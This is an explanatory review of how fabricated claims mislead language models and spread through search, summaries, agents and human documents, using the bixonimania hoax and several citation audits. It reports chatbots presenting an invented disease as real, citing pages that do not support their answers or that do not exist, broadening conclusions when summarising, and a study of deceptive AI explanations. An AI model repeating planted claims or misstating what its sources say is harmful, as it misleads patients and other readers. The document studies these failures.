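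Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the only model in the study trained to reason, was somewhat more resistant than the ordinary version. With one misleading passage, its accuracy fell by 22.1% on the low-scoring facts and 12.3% on the high-scoring ones. It also declined to answer more often when its knowledge was weak, and the accuracy figures exclude declined questions. So the evidence is against step-by-step prompting as a general remedy, but it doesn't show that training a model to reason makes it more likely to accept false claims.

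### Missing provenance

Models might accept a fabricated memo because nothing they have received distinguishes it from a real one. Training texts and retrieved passages often lack reliable source labels.

This can explain much only if models are able to use such labels. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that they can. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on statements that a made-up alias stood for a famous person, such as Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters, which served as source names. The training data also included questions and answers about the aliases, and the answers always agreed with the statements from one source and contradicted those from the other.

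In a second stage, the model trained on new statements from both sources, without questions or answers that could confirm them. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement came from the previously reliable source. The strings had no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned the difference from the first stage. The effect was small but significant, and stronger in larger models.

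The advantage was also fragile, since it depended on the order of the words within a statement. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did even better on statements from a third source it had never seen than on those from the reliable one, and they could not explain this result. Their experiment, like that of Li and colleagues, concerns what a model learns in training. A model may store less from an unreliable source and still repeat what that source wrote when the text is in its context.

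False source labels can also mislead models. In tests by Xu and colleagues, models lost more accuracy when the misleading passage was attributed to a blog, an academic paper or a well-known news outlet than when it was attributed to a friend or the media in general. Missing provenance can explain why a model fails to reject a memo from a known hoaxer, but not why it trusts a memo falsely attributed to a hospital.

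### Which explanations have causal evidence

The causal evidence for the explanation based on style covers what a model learns, but not what it accepts in its context. When Li and colleagues changed which style agreed with the other data, the model's preference changed too. Extending this result to claims in context is an inference, and the mixed results on style in context give some reason to doubt it.

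Instruction tuning measurably affects susceptibility in small models from 2023 and 2024. However, it combines many kinds of training, and developers rarely publish the details, so the measurements can't show how much of the effect comes from learning to use documents and how much from learning to agree with people. Changing who supplied the document isolates the influence of the user's role, which is one part of the effect. Xu and colleagues trained models on varied contexts, and their results are more specific evidence that how a model learns to treat its context affects how easily it gives up a fact.

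Researchers have also switched reasoning on and off in the models they tested, so its effect on those models is causal. Establishing the proposed mechanism would still require checking whether the models accepted the false premise in their written reasoning and built on it, and whether removing those steps restored the right answer.

The provenance explanation fits the pattern but has little other support. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model can learn to favor a reliable source, but this does not show that models accept professional-looking fabrications because source labels are missing.

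Researchers could test the first explanation more decisively by training several copies of one model, each on texts in which polished writing was a good, poor or misleading sign of truth. They would then give each copy the Tarvolin forum post and the memo, along with true claims in both styles. If the copies differed in how much more readily they accepted the memo than the post, the cause would be what they had learned about style.

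## How a fabricated claim spreads through AI systems

The experiments described so far tested models on text that researchers had prepared. In ordinary use, a person may copy a model's answer into a document that another model later reads. A false claim can pass through five steps this way, and it tends to lose signs that it is false and gain signs that it is true. This could happen to the invented Tarvolin memo.

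| Step | What happens | What the claim may lose | What it may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Someone posts the memo on a website | Any sign that its author made it up | Professional wording and a web address |
| Indexing and retrieval | A search system stores the page and fetches a passage from it | The rest of the page, including any disclaimer | A place among genuine results |
| Answer | A chatbot tells a pharmacist that the dose is 20 mg | The information that the source was an unsigned memo | Fluent wording, sometimes with a link |
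| Human document | The pharmacist puts the new dose in a newsletter | The information that a chatbot supplied it | A real author, an institution and perhaps a citation |
| Return | Search engines index the newsletter and developers collect it for training | The connection to the memo | The appearance of a second source |

A claim can also spread without going through every step. The pharmacist might have found the memo through an ordinary search, so the error in the newsletter would not show that a chatbot was involved.

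### An invented eye disease

The best-documented case is bixonimania, a fictitious eye disease that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented with her colleagues in early 2024. It supposedly causes sore eyes and discolored eyelids after too much exposure to blue light from screens. The team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 feature in *Nature*.

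In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a model's answers. She invented a researcher and a university because she expected AI systems to give more weight to a named academic than to a company.

The team also planted clues so that anyone who read the papers would see they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university and its city are both fictional. In the acknowledgments, the team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and a Professor Ross Geller, and listed the Sideshow Bob Foundation and the Galactic Triad among the funders. At least one paper said outright that it was made up. The name of the invented eye disease was also wrong, because doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry.

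In April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said excessive exposure to blue light caused it, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease. Those are weaker evidence that a model had found the team's texts, because a model can make up a definition for almost any medical-sounding word. Other answers were to questions about eyelid discoloration and blue light, and a model could hardly have used the word "bixonimania" in those unless the word had come from the team.

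Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described the symptoms, a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. Patients who asked one short question might never have seen the name. The published accounts do not record how often it appeared.

### What the dates rule out

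| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 16, 2024 | First blog post |
| April 2024 | First reported chatbot answers |
| April 26, 2024 | First preprint |
| May 6, 2024 | Second preprint |
| November 27, 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that cites the second preprint |
| March 30, 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| April 7, 2026 | *Nature* publishes Stokel-Walker's feature |

The first preprint appeared nearly six weeks after the first blog post, so its academic format can only have influenced the chatbots' answers from the last few days of April. Some reports date the first answers to April 13, before any preprint existed. If they are right, the chatbots must have relied on the blog posts or other informal mentions for those answers.

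The preprints may have influenced later answers, but the case can't show by how much because the team did not publish a second invented disease only in blogs for comparison. Osmanovic Thunström had expected neither the blogs nor the preprints to get through, but both did.

The short interval also makes it more likely that the earliest answers came from search than from training. Osmanovic Thunström describes the project as a demonstration of how training data works, and names Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers use. But developers usually collect training text months before they release a model, so a chatbot that repeated a blog post within weeks had probably found it through a search engine.

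If so, the chatbot may never have received the jokes. An acknowledgment thanking the crew of the Enterprise has little to do with a question about eyelids, so the search may have left it out. That would explain how a model could miss such obvious signs, but the published accounts do not show which text any chatbot had in its context.

### The paper in *Cureus*

In November 2024, bixonimania entered the peer-reviewed literature. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in Mullana, India. In the discussion section, they describe bixonimania as "an emerging form" of this condition linked to blue light, and add that research on the mechanism is underway. The source is the second preprint, but the sentence doesn't warn readers about it.

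The claim looks much more credible in its new context because it comes directly after a real result. Patients with more severe dark circles spent more time in front of screens, averaging 3.1 hours for mild cases, 5.3 for moderate ones and 6.6 for severe ones. A reader could easily take these figures as support for bixonimania, but the study did not measure blue light or diagnose anyone with the disease.

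The paper cited the preprint as the source of the claim. The reference gives the "lying loser" name and the preprint's full title, which ends by describing the study as a randomized trial "with an r-BS design". Readers who followed the link before the server removed the preprints could have discovered the hoax within minutes. A model that received only the sentence from the discussion section would have seen a bracketed number instead of these details.

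*Cureus* retracted the paper 16 months later. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), is listed under the authors' names but is a statement from the journal. In it, the journal says that the work included three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and that the editors no longer have confidence in the paper's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagreed with the decision.

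The team's texts led to chatbot answers and, separately, to the *Cureus* paper. Neither the paper nor the notice shows that a chatbot suggested the reference, and the authors could have found the preprint with an ordinary search. Smithsonian magazine takes the citation as a sign that the authors had not read the preprint, which seems likely, but people were citing unread papers long before chatbots existed.

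The paper's effect on later answers is also uncertain. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the citation made models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible, but she gives no measurements from before and after November 2024, and the chatbots had already described the disease as real that April.

### Search systems and machine-written text

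Researchers have measured some of the five steps separately. At the retrieval step, a search system ranks similar documents. Several studies found that dense retrievers, which compare texts as vectors, tended to rank text written by a language model above human text with the same meaning. If so, a rumor could rise in the results just because someone had a chatbot rewrite it.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found that this preference depends on how developers train the retriever. They used two collections of human-written passages and versions that Llama 2 had rewritten without changing the meaning. SciFact contains scientific abstracts, and NQ320K contains passages that answer common questions. The researchers mixed both versions together, ran the searches and scored how well each version ranked. The preference is

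> Relative Δ = 2 × (*H* − *M*) / (*H* + *M*) × 100%

where *H* is the score of the human versions and *M* that of the machine versions. A negative value means that the retriever favored machine-written text. (The formula in the paper omits the factor of 2, but the reported values include it.)

The table gives the scores for the top result only. They are roughly the percentage of searches in which the right document came first in that version.

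| Retriever | Training on MS MARCO | SciFact: human, machine, preference | NQ320K: human, machine, preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | No | 27.7, 22.7, +19.9 | 23.5, 19.6, +17.7 |
| Contriever | Yes | 24.0, 31.0, −25.5 | 25.9, 32.5, −22.6 |
| E5-Base | No | 5.3, 20.3, −117.2 | 33.2, 19.7, +51.0 |
| E5-Base | Yes | 9.3, 13.7, −37.7 | 11.2, 13.3, −17.2 |

MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with relevant passages, is the most common choice for this kind of training. Contriever favored human-written text in both collections before training on MS MARCO and machine-written text in both afterward. E5-Base had no consistent preference before the training and favored machine-written text afterward, although on SciFact the training reduced an extreme preference.

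The Contriever result is more convincing than the E5-Base result. When Xion and Nejdl trained E5-Base themselves, the total of its two NQ320K scores fell from 52.9 to 24.5, so it became much worse at finding the right document in either version. Its new preference may be partly a side effect of that decline. But the finished version of E5, which its developers trained on MS MARCO and other data, also favored machine text and did not have this problem.

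Researchers disagree about why retrievers prefer machine-written text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the preference to the text's low perplexity, meaning that its wording is highly predictable. Xion and Nejdl tested this by measuring perplexity with the retrievers' own encoders, and found that it agreed with relevance only about as often as expected by chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that some surface features happen to correlate with relevance in the training data, and that retrievers learn to use these features as a shortcut. This explanation fits the finding that the preference appears during training.

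In these experiments both versions had the same content, so the retrievers did not favor false claims. But a chatbot's page about the Tarvolin memo could rank above the memo itself, and the next reader would then get the claim without its source. It is less clear whether this happens on the open web, because Llama 2 is an old model and commercial search engines also use signals such as links between sites.

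### What summaries leave out

A chatbot then turns what it found into an answer, often dropping qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. One trial had found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Its summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added a general statement about safety.

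Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people without a number or a limit, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the other 80 gained one when a model summarized them.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
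|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

The paper gives these counts as percentages of all 100 abstracts, which understates the problem. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of the conclusions it could have broadened, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 89%.

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions more than doubled. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, reduced the odds of a broad conclusion, which were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

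The paper recommends Claude for scientific summaries because none of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. That overstates the contrast between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5, which behaved almost alike. Their estimated odds of a broad conclusion were about 2.3 and 2.4 times those of the abstracts, and their *p*-values, 0.064 and 0.047, fell on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

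Human experts did better on the same task. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with those in a digest that specialists write for other doctors. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how broad their conclusions were. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the specialists' summaries. A university press office might have done worse than the specialists, because it has reasons to promote its research.

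Some of these changes are harmless. Changing "surgery was associated with less cancer" to "surgery is associated with less cancer" mainly alters the tense, and the new version may well be true. All of the texts were genuine, and the models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. The results show that models often remove the limits on a claim, so a fabricated claim could lose a phrase such as "in one unconfirmed report". They do not show how often a model would leave out a plain statement that the whole paper was made up.

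### From one agent to another

Many systems now divide work among several agents, which are models that can use tools and act over several steps. One agent might find Tarvolin's dose in an unsigned memo and send the line "20 mg daily since May" to the agent that updates the patient's record. The second agent would receive only that line, so it could not detect that the memo was unsigned.

Losses of this kind could accumulate. Suppose each agent summarizes the previous agent's text and has a 60% chance of removing a limit on a claim, the same rate at which ChatGPT-4o broadened conclusions. The limit would survive one summary 40% of the time, two summaries 16% of the time and three about 6%. This assumes that each summary carries the same risk, but a limit that survives the first summary may be a prominent one that the next agent also keeps.

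The available evidence covers only single transfers of a claim. Xu and colleagues showed that one misleading message from a simulated colleague can make a model give up a correct answer, but they wrote the message themselves, so no agent had to believe the error before passing it on. Models can also pass on doubt, as GPT-4.1 did with its warnings in the MisBelief experiment. A long chain of agents could plausibly turn a rumor into an accepted fact, but these experiments do not show that happening.

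### Whether people catch the error

A person who puts a chatbot's answer in a document could also stop a fabricated claim from spreading further. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people resist a wrong answer when it comes with a reason. Its 589 American participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received AI feedback that was sometimes wrong, and could then revise their ratings. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is true". Others also saw an explanation by GPT-3 that began "This is true because".

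| Headline | Effect of a wrong label on belief | Further effect of a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False, labeled true | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True, labeled false | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The wrong explanations therefore misled people more than the label alone did, but the label caused most of the effect. Wrong feedback also lowered participants' ratings of true headlines by more than twice as much as it raised their ratings of false ones.

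Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. This comparison, which they had not planned in advance, was based on how much each rating changed. Someone who already rates a true headline 4.2 can move up by only 0.8 points after an honest explanation, but down by 3.2 after a deceptive one. Honest explanations may have changed ratings less because many people were nearly right to begin with.

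Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when an explanation did not support its conclusion than when it did. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation, although the study did not test their actual knowledge.

The researchers generated several explanations for each headline and selected among them, so the explanations were better than a typical wrong answer from GPT-3. Newer models may produce convincing ones without selection. Because the experiment ended with a rating, it also can't show how often people repeat a claim they believe without checking it. A pharmacist who believes a chatbot, for example, might still look up the dose before printing it in a newsletter.

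### When the document comes back

Once the newsletter is online, a search engine can find it as easily as the original memo. A model that retrieves both may treat the copy as corroboration. This risk is greatest in a data void, where searches return little reliable information. Propaganda sites can also publish such copies deliberately.

Machine-written text could also change search systems. Xion and Nejdl found that training retrievers on text by Llama 2 gave them a pronounced preference for machine-written text. As such text becomes more common on the web, developers may unintentionally train new retrievers on it, and those retrievers would then favor it too. So far, experiments support only the effect of the training, and the rest is a prediction.

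Corrections reach AI systems the same way the false claim does, but they can be harder to find. The *Cureus* retraction notice mentions "a fictitious disease" but never uses the word "bixonimania". A search for that word would match the retracted paper more closely than the notice, so a model would have to rely on the journal's retraction label or follow the link between the two documents. When the preprint server removed the two papers, it also removed the jokes that gave the hoax away, so anyone who later found the disease in the *Cureus* paper could no longer check the source as easily.

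Publicity was more effective at correcting chatbots' answers. Chatbots were still suggesting bixonimania in 2026 to people who listed its symptoms, but several began to give corrected answers after *Nature* published its feature. The disease now has a Wikipedia page that describes it as a fake. Because of this publicity, nobody can repeat the original test with the same disease. A chatbot that rejects bixonimania today may be drawing on coverage of the hoax, and could still present another invented disease as real if a blog post describes it.

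## Checking sources and counting repetitions

A reader could have taken the *Cureus* paper as confirmation that bixonimania exists, but the paper's source was the hoaxers' own preprint. Checking a source involves four questions, and a good answer to one doesn't answer the others. The table applies them to a newsletter that seems to confirm the Tarvolin claim.

| Question | What would count as a yes | How the newsletter could still mislead |
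|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The link opens a hospital's newsletter | It may give 20 mg as the dose for patients over 80 only |
| Does it say what is claimed? | It gives 20 mg as the new dose for everyone | A fundraiser with no medical training may have written it |
| Is it reliable on this matter? | A pharmacist who usually gets doses right wrote it | The pharmacist may have taken this dose from a chatbot that had read the memo |
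| Is it independent of the other sources? | The pharmacist phoned the manufacturer | The person who answered may have been wrong |

The easiest of these checks is whether a source exists, yet chatbots have often cited sources that don't. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, about cancer, vaccines and other health topics. None gave a fully accurate list of references, partly because some were fabricated, according to HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). A source can also exist and still be unreliable. McGill Office for Science and Society's *The Parallel World of Fakery* describes sham scientific societies and official-sounding medical boards that imitate legitimate ones.

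### Three reports or three copies

Independence matters because of how evidence adds up. Suppose a reader gives the Tarvolin claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. The reader then finds three reports of the new dose, each three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the writers of the reports found out separately, each report multiplies the odds by 3:

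> 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or a probability of 75%

If two of the reports are copies of the other one, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so each multiplies the odds by only 1:

> 1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 1/3, or a probability of 25%

A reader who mistook the copies for separate reports would be three times as confident as the evidence justifies.

Many real cases fall in between, because people sometimes check a claim before they repeat it. Suppose two newsletter editors saw the memo, and each would reprint a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time. Each newsletter then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the probability rises to 43%. How much a repetition should count depends on how its writer came to believe the claim, which a list of links doesn't show. A shared mistake or odd phrase is a better sign of copying than matching figures, which are a poor sign because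 honest reports of the same dose also agree.

### How models weigh sources and repetitions

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models respond to named sources and to repeated information. The models, which anyone can download, have between 3 and 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families. All are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

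Each question came with two tables about the same invented person, building, event or other entity. The tables in each of the 7,440 pairs differed in one detail, such as the person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. No model could have learned the answer in training, and the table format removed differences in writing style.

The sources were also invented. They included government agencies suited to the entity (for example, a civil registry for a person), newspapers, people with ordinary names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

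The researchers asked each model to choose between answers A and B, first without sources and then with a source named for each table. They measured source preference as the change in the probability of A:

> SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model assigns answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B. The preference for the government is then 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over all the pairs and showed the tables in both orders, since models often favor an answer because of its position.

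All 13 models preferred information with a source to information marked "No source available". Overall, they favored government sources, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers had more influence. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

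This order is often sensible. A civil registry, for example, should be a more reliable source for someone's date of birth than a stranger online. But neither table was true, so the experiment can't show whether following the order would make a model more accurate.

The source a model says it trusts doesn't always predict its answers. When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models stated the same preference they had shown in their answers, but more strongly, in 139 of 195 comparisons. In 38 comparisons, they stated the opposite preference.

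#### The effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues then gave the models conflicting claims from one government agency and from social media users, repeating the users' claim in different ways. The table shows how much each arrangement changed the models' average preference from its level without the repetition or the extra user.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift, in percentage points | Version the models preferred |
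|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.04 | Social media |
| Identical tables from two users, shown separately | 33.90 | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.17 | Government |

Showing one user's table twice reversed the preference for the government, although the second copy added no evidence. Attributing that copy to a different user increased the shift by less than 4 points, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text and very little to the number of people behind it. In the Tarvolin example, this would be like moving from 25% toward 75% because the same report appeared three times.

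Repetition also helped information that had no source. Once it appeared twice, the models mostly chose it over sourced information. Schuster and colleagues cite research on a similar mistake in people, the illusory truth effect, in which hearing a statement again makes people judge it more accurate.

#### Declining to answer

The models had to choose A or B in these tests, so the researchers repeated the comparison of source types with a third option, "Can't be answered". Without named sources, this was the right choice because nothing favored either table. Only Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability above 50% (59.4%). Seven of the 13 models gave it less than 4%, with or without named sources.

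Size was not the only reason models differed in how much probability they gave the third option, not choosing an answer. OLMo-2-32B gave it 0.2%, while the smaller Qwen2.5-14B gave it 46.2% without sources and 55.9% with them. Naming the sources did not consistently make models more likely to choose an answer, even though a choice is easier to defend when a civil registry supports one side. For Qwen2.5-72B, the probability of the third option rose from 29.8% to 40.2% when the sources were named.

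#### Training a model to ignore repetition

An instruction to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues had more success with training, which they tried on one small model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained a copy of the model to answer as the original had answered before any table was repeated. The training minimized

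> *L* = 0.2 × D(*T* ‖ *S*₁) + 0.8 × D(*T* ‖ *S*₂)

Here *T* is the original model's answer probabilities without repetition, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the copy's probabilities without and with repetition. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second penalizes any change that repetition causes.

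The training used only newspapers and people identified by name as sources, while the tests used government agencies and social media users. The researchers also added a prompt telling the model to consider credibility. The table shows the combined result.

| Test | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for the government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9, 9.55 | 29.6, 21.5 |
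| Government against social media | 33.2, 7.2 | 3.4, 9.1 |

The headline figure of 79.2% is the reduction in the effect of repetition in a test where the government's version competed with an unsourced one. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government in that test.

Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that a program that deleted duplicates would also have worked here, because the repeated tables were exact copies. Copies on the web are harder to find because people and chatbots reword them. It is also unclear how the trained model would treat independent reports. If it had learned to discount anything it had read before, it would stay near 25% in the Tarvolin example when it should reach 75%.

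### Real pages that don't support the answer

Schuster and colleagues gave models the sources, but commercial assistants find their own. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent audits, collected 112,000 answers from ten models with web search, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Perplexity's Sonar. The questions were the titles of 11,200 posts from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask for expert help with subjects such as law, medicine and programming. The researchers then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with the answers.

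Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations led to pages that would not open. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address that had been shut down months earlier. The source was real and well chosen, but a user could not have checked it.

Of the 761,495 citations that the researchers could evaluate, 30.6% pointed to a page that either did not support the statement or was only loosely related to it. Most of the others pointed to a page that fully supported the statement, and few fell in between.

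GPT-5's failure rate was 42.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 12.3%. Part of this gap could come from how the researchers matched text to citations. Anthropic's system returns the exact passage that goes with each citation, but for OpenAI's models the researchers took two sentences around each citation mark. Those sentences could include statements that GPT-5 had not attributed to the page.

GPT-5 did much better in an earlier audit by Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, which found that the cited sources supported 84.5% of the model's factual statements. The two studies used different questions and counted differently. Vykopal and colleagues credited a statement if any cited source supported it, whereas Seo and colleagues scored each citation separately. An answer with one good link and two useless ones could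 therefore do well by the first measure and badly by the second.

### Unsuitable sources

A page can fully support an answer and still be a poor source for it. Seo and colleagues scored each source by its type and subject, using a grid that specialists had reviewed. A wiki or forum gets the highest score for programming, where experts do much of their work in public, and the lowest for medicine. By this standard, 27.1% of the assistants' citations came from unsuitable sources. The rate was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance, where a bad source could do the most harm, and 21.1% in other subjects.

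The models with faithful citations were often not the ones with suitable sources, so a good result on one check is weak evidence of a good result on the other. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, compared with 30.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. All ten models gave the same answer to a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs, most of which did not support the text they were cited for.

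Choosing a larger model from the same company made little difference to the suitability of sources. Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability, which suggests that the search system behind an assistant matters more than the model that writes the answer. Perplexity's reasoning model had fewer unsupported citations than its ordinary one (18.0% against 34.1%), but the share of unsuitable sources changed by less than 2 percentage points. The study covered only five companies, so these percentages are rough.

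Assistants also cite many pages, which makes it more likely that an answer includes a bad citation. Depending on the model, between 71.3% and 96.1% of answers had at least one citation that failed a check. Those answers were not necessarily wrong, since their other citations may have been good.

#### Claims that fact-checkers had already debunked

Vykopal and colleagues studied which sources assistants cite when a user asks about misinformation. They selected 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters. They asked about each claim in six ways, three as someone checking it would and three as someone who believed it would. They used the assistants' public websites, as an ordinary user would.

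| Assistant | Sources per chat | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Chats with a disinformation source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

Non-credible sources were rare, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited so many pages that about one chat in seven included a disinformation site. The four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, and roughly three-quarters of these had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda.

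An assistant may cite a propaganda site to show where a rumor began, without accepting the site's claims. Only 0.1% to 1.4% of the assistants' factual statements relied on non-credible sources. But in Qwen Chat's answers that cited at least one non-credible source, such sources supported about 60% of the factual statements.

The user's apparent belief made little difference. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% for the skeptical user and 2.7% for the believer, and the margins of error overlapped. GPT-5's share of credible sources was higher in the 58 chats in which its thinking mode switched on (85.8%, against 69.8% in the rest). But the mode switched on automatically, so the difference may reflect the questions that triggered it.

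These results probably make assistants look safer than they would be with a new fabrication. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, and their sites made up 27.0% of GPT-4o's citations and 35.3% of Perplexity's. An assistant asked about the Tarvolin memo on the day it appeared would have had no fact-check to cite.

#### Clinics as sources on stem cells

Companies that sell a treatment have a reason to publish pages about it, and search assistants find those pages. The Niche's *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (2024) reported that Google's AI summary on stem cells for cerebral palsy was largely wrong and seemed to draw on a for-profit clinic in Ukraine.

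Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada have since measured how common such sources are. According to SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), they asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" from five cities. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links. Of the sources, 49.1% were research institutions, 23.4% were businesses selling treatments, and 3.7% were government or other public institutions.

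| Chatbot | Share of sources that were for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Head Topics' *SFU Study Reveals AI Chatbots Promote For-Profit Stem Cell Clinics* reports that every prompt asked for sources with links, so the chatbots may have given more links than they would have otherwise. The published figures also describe only the sources, not the advice, and an answer could link to a clinic while warning against its treatment.

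The clinics' pages still show how a source can pass two checks and fail the next. The pages exist and do promote stem cells, but their owners profit if the reader believes them. Some of the clinics didn't offer stem cells, and 17.3% of the for-profit links led to providers of applied behavior analysis, a therapy for autistic people. The researchers think these providers wrote about stem cells only to appear in more searches.

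### Credible sources and accurate answers

The evidence that better sources lead to better answers is surprisingly weak. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots and tested three models on them with and without web search. The table covers the factual questions, with accuracy scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Highly credible sources | Different websites |
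|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 | 77.0% | 802 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 | 67.1% | 5,844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 | 63.2% | 4,950 |

Only Gemini improved significantly with search, although it had the lowest share of highly credible sources. GPT-5.4 had the highest share and barely improved. One explanation is that GPT-5.4 already knew most of the answers. Another is that a site's reputation is a poor guide to whether a particular page answers a particular question.

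The accuracy scores are also not fully independent of the assistants' sources, because they came from an automatic fact-checker that looked for evidence through Google Search. If the checker and the assistant found the same page, an error repeated from that page would count as correct. This could favor Gemini in particular, since it is Google's model.

None of these audits measured whether an assistant's sources were independent of one another. Ceron and colleagues counted websites, which measures variety, but a thousand websites may all carry one news agency's story. An audit of independence would have to trace each page's claim to its origin and count the origins. If a chatbot cited a blog post, a preprint and the *Cureus* paper for bixonimania, the usual method would count three sources, although all three share one origin.

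### The limits of website ratings

Vykopal et al. and Ceron et al. both took most of their credibility scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news sites and other publishers. It had rated about 8,000 web domains at the time of the 2025 audit. Vykopal et al. left unrated sites out of their percentages, which avoids guessing but misses unreliable sites that have no rating. For example, if someone set up a new website to publish the Tarvolin memo, the site would be unrated, so an assistant that cited it would not be counted as citing a bad source.

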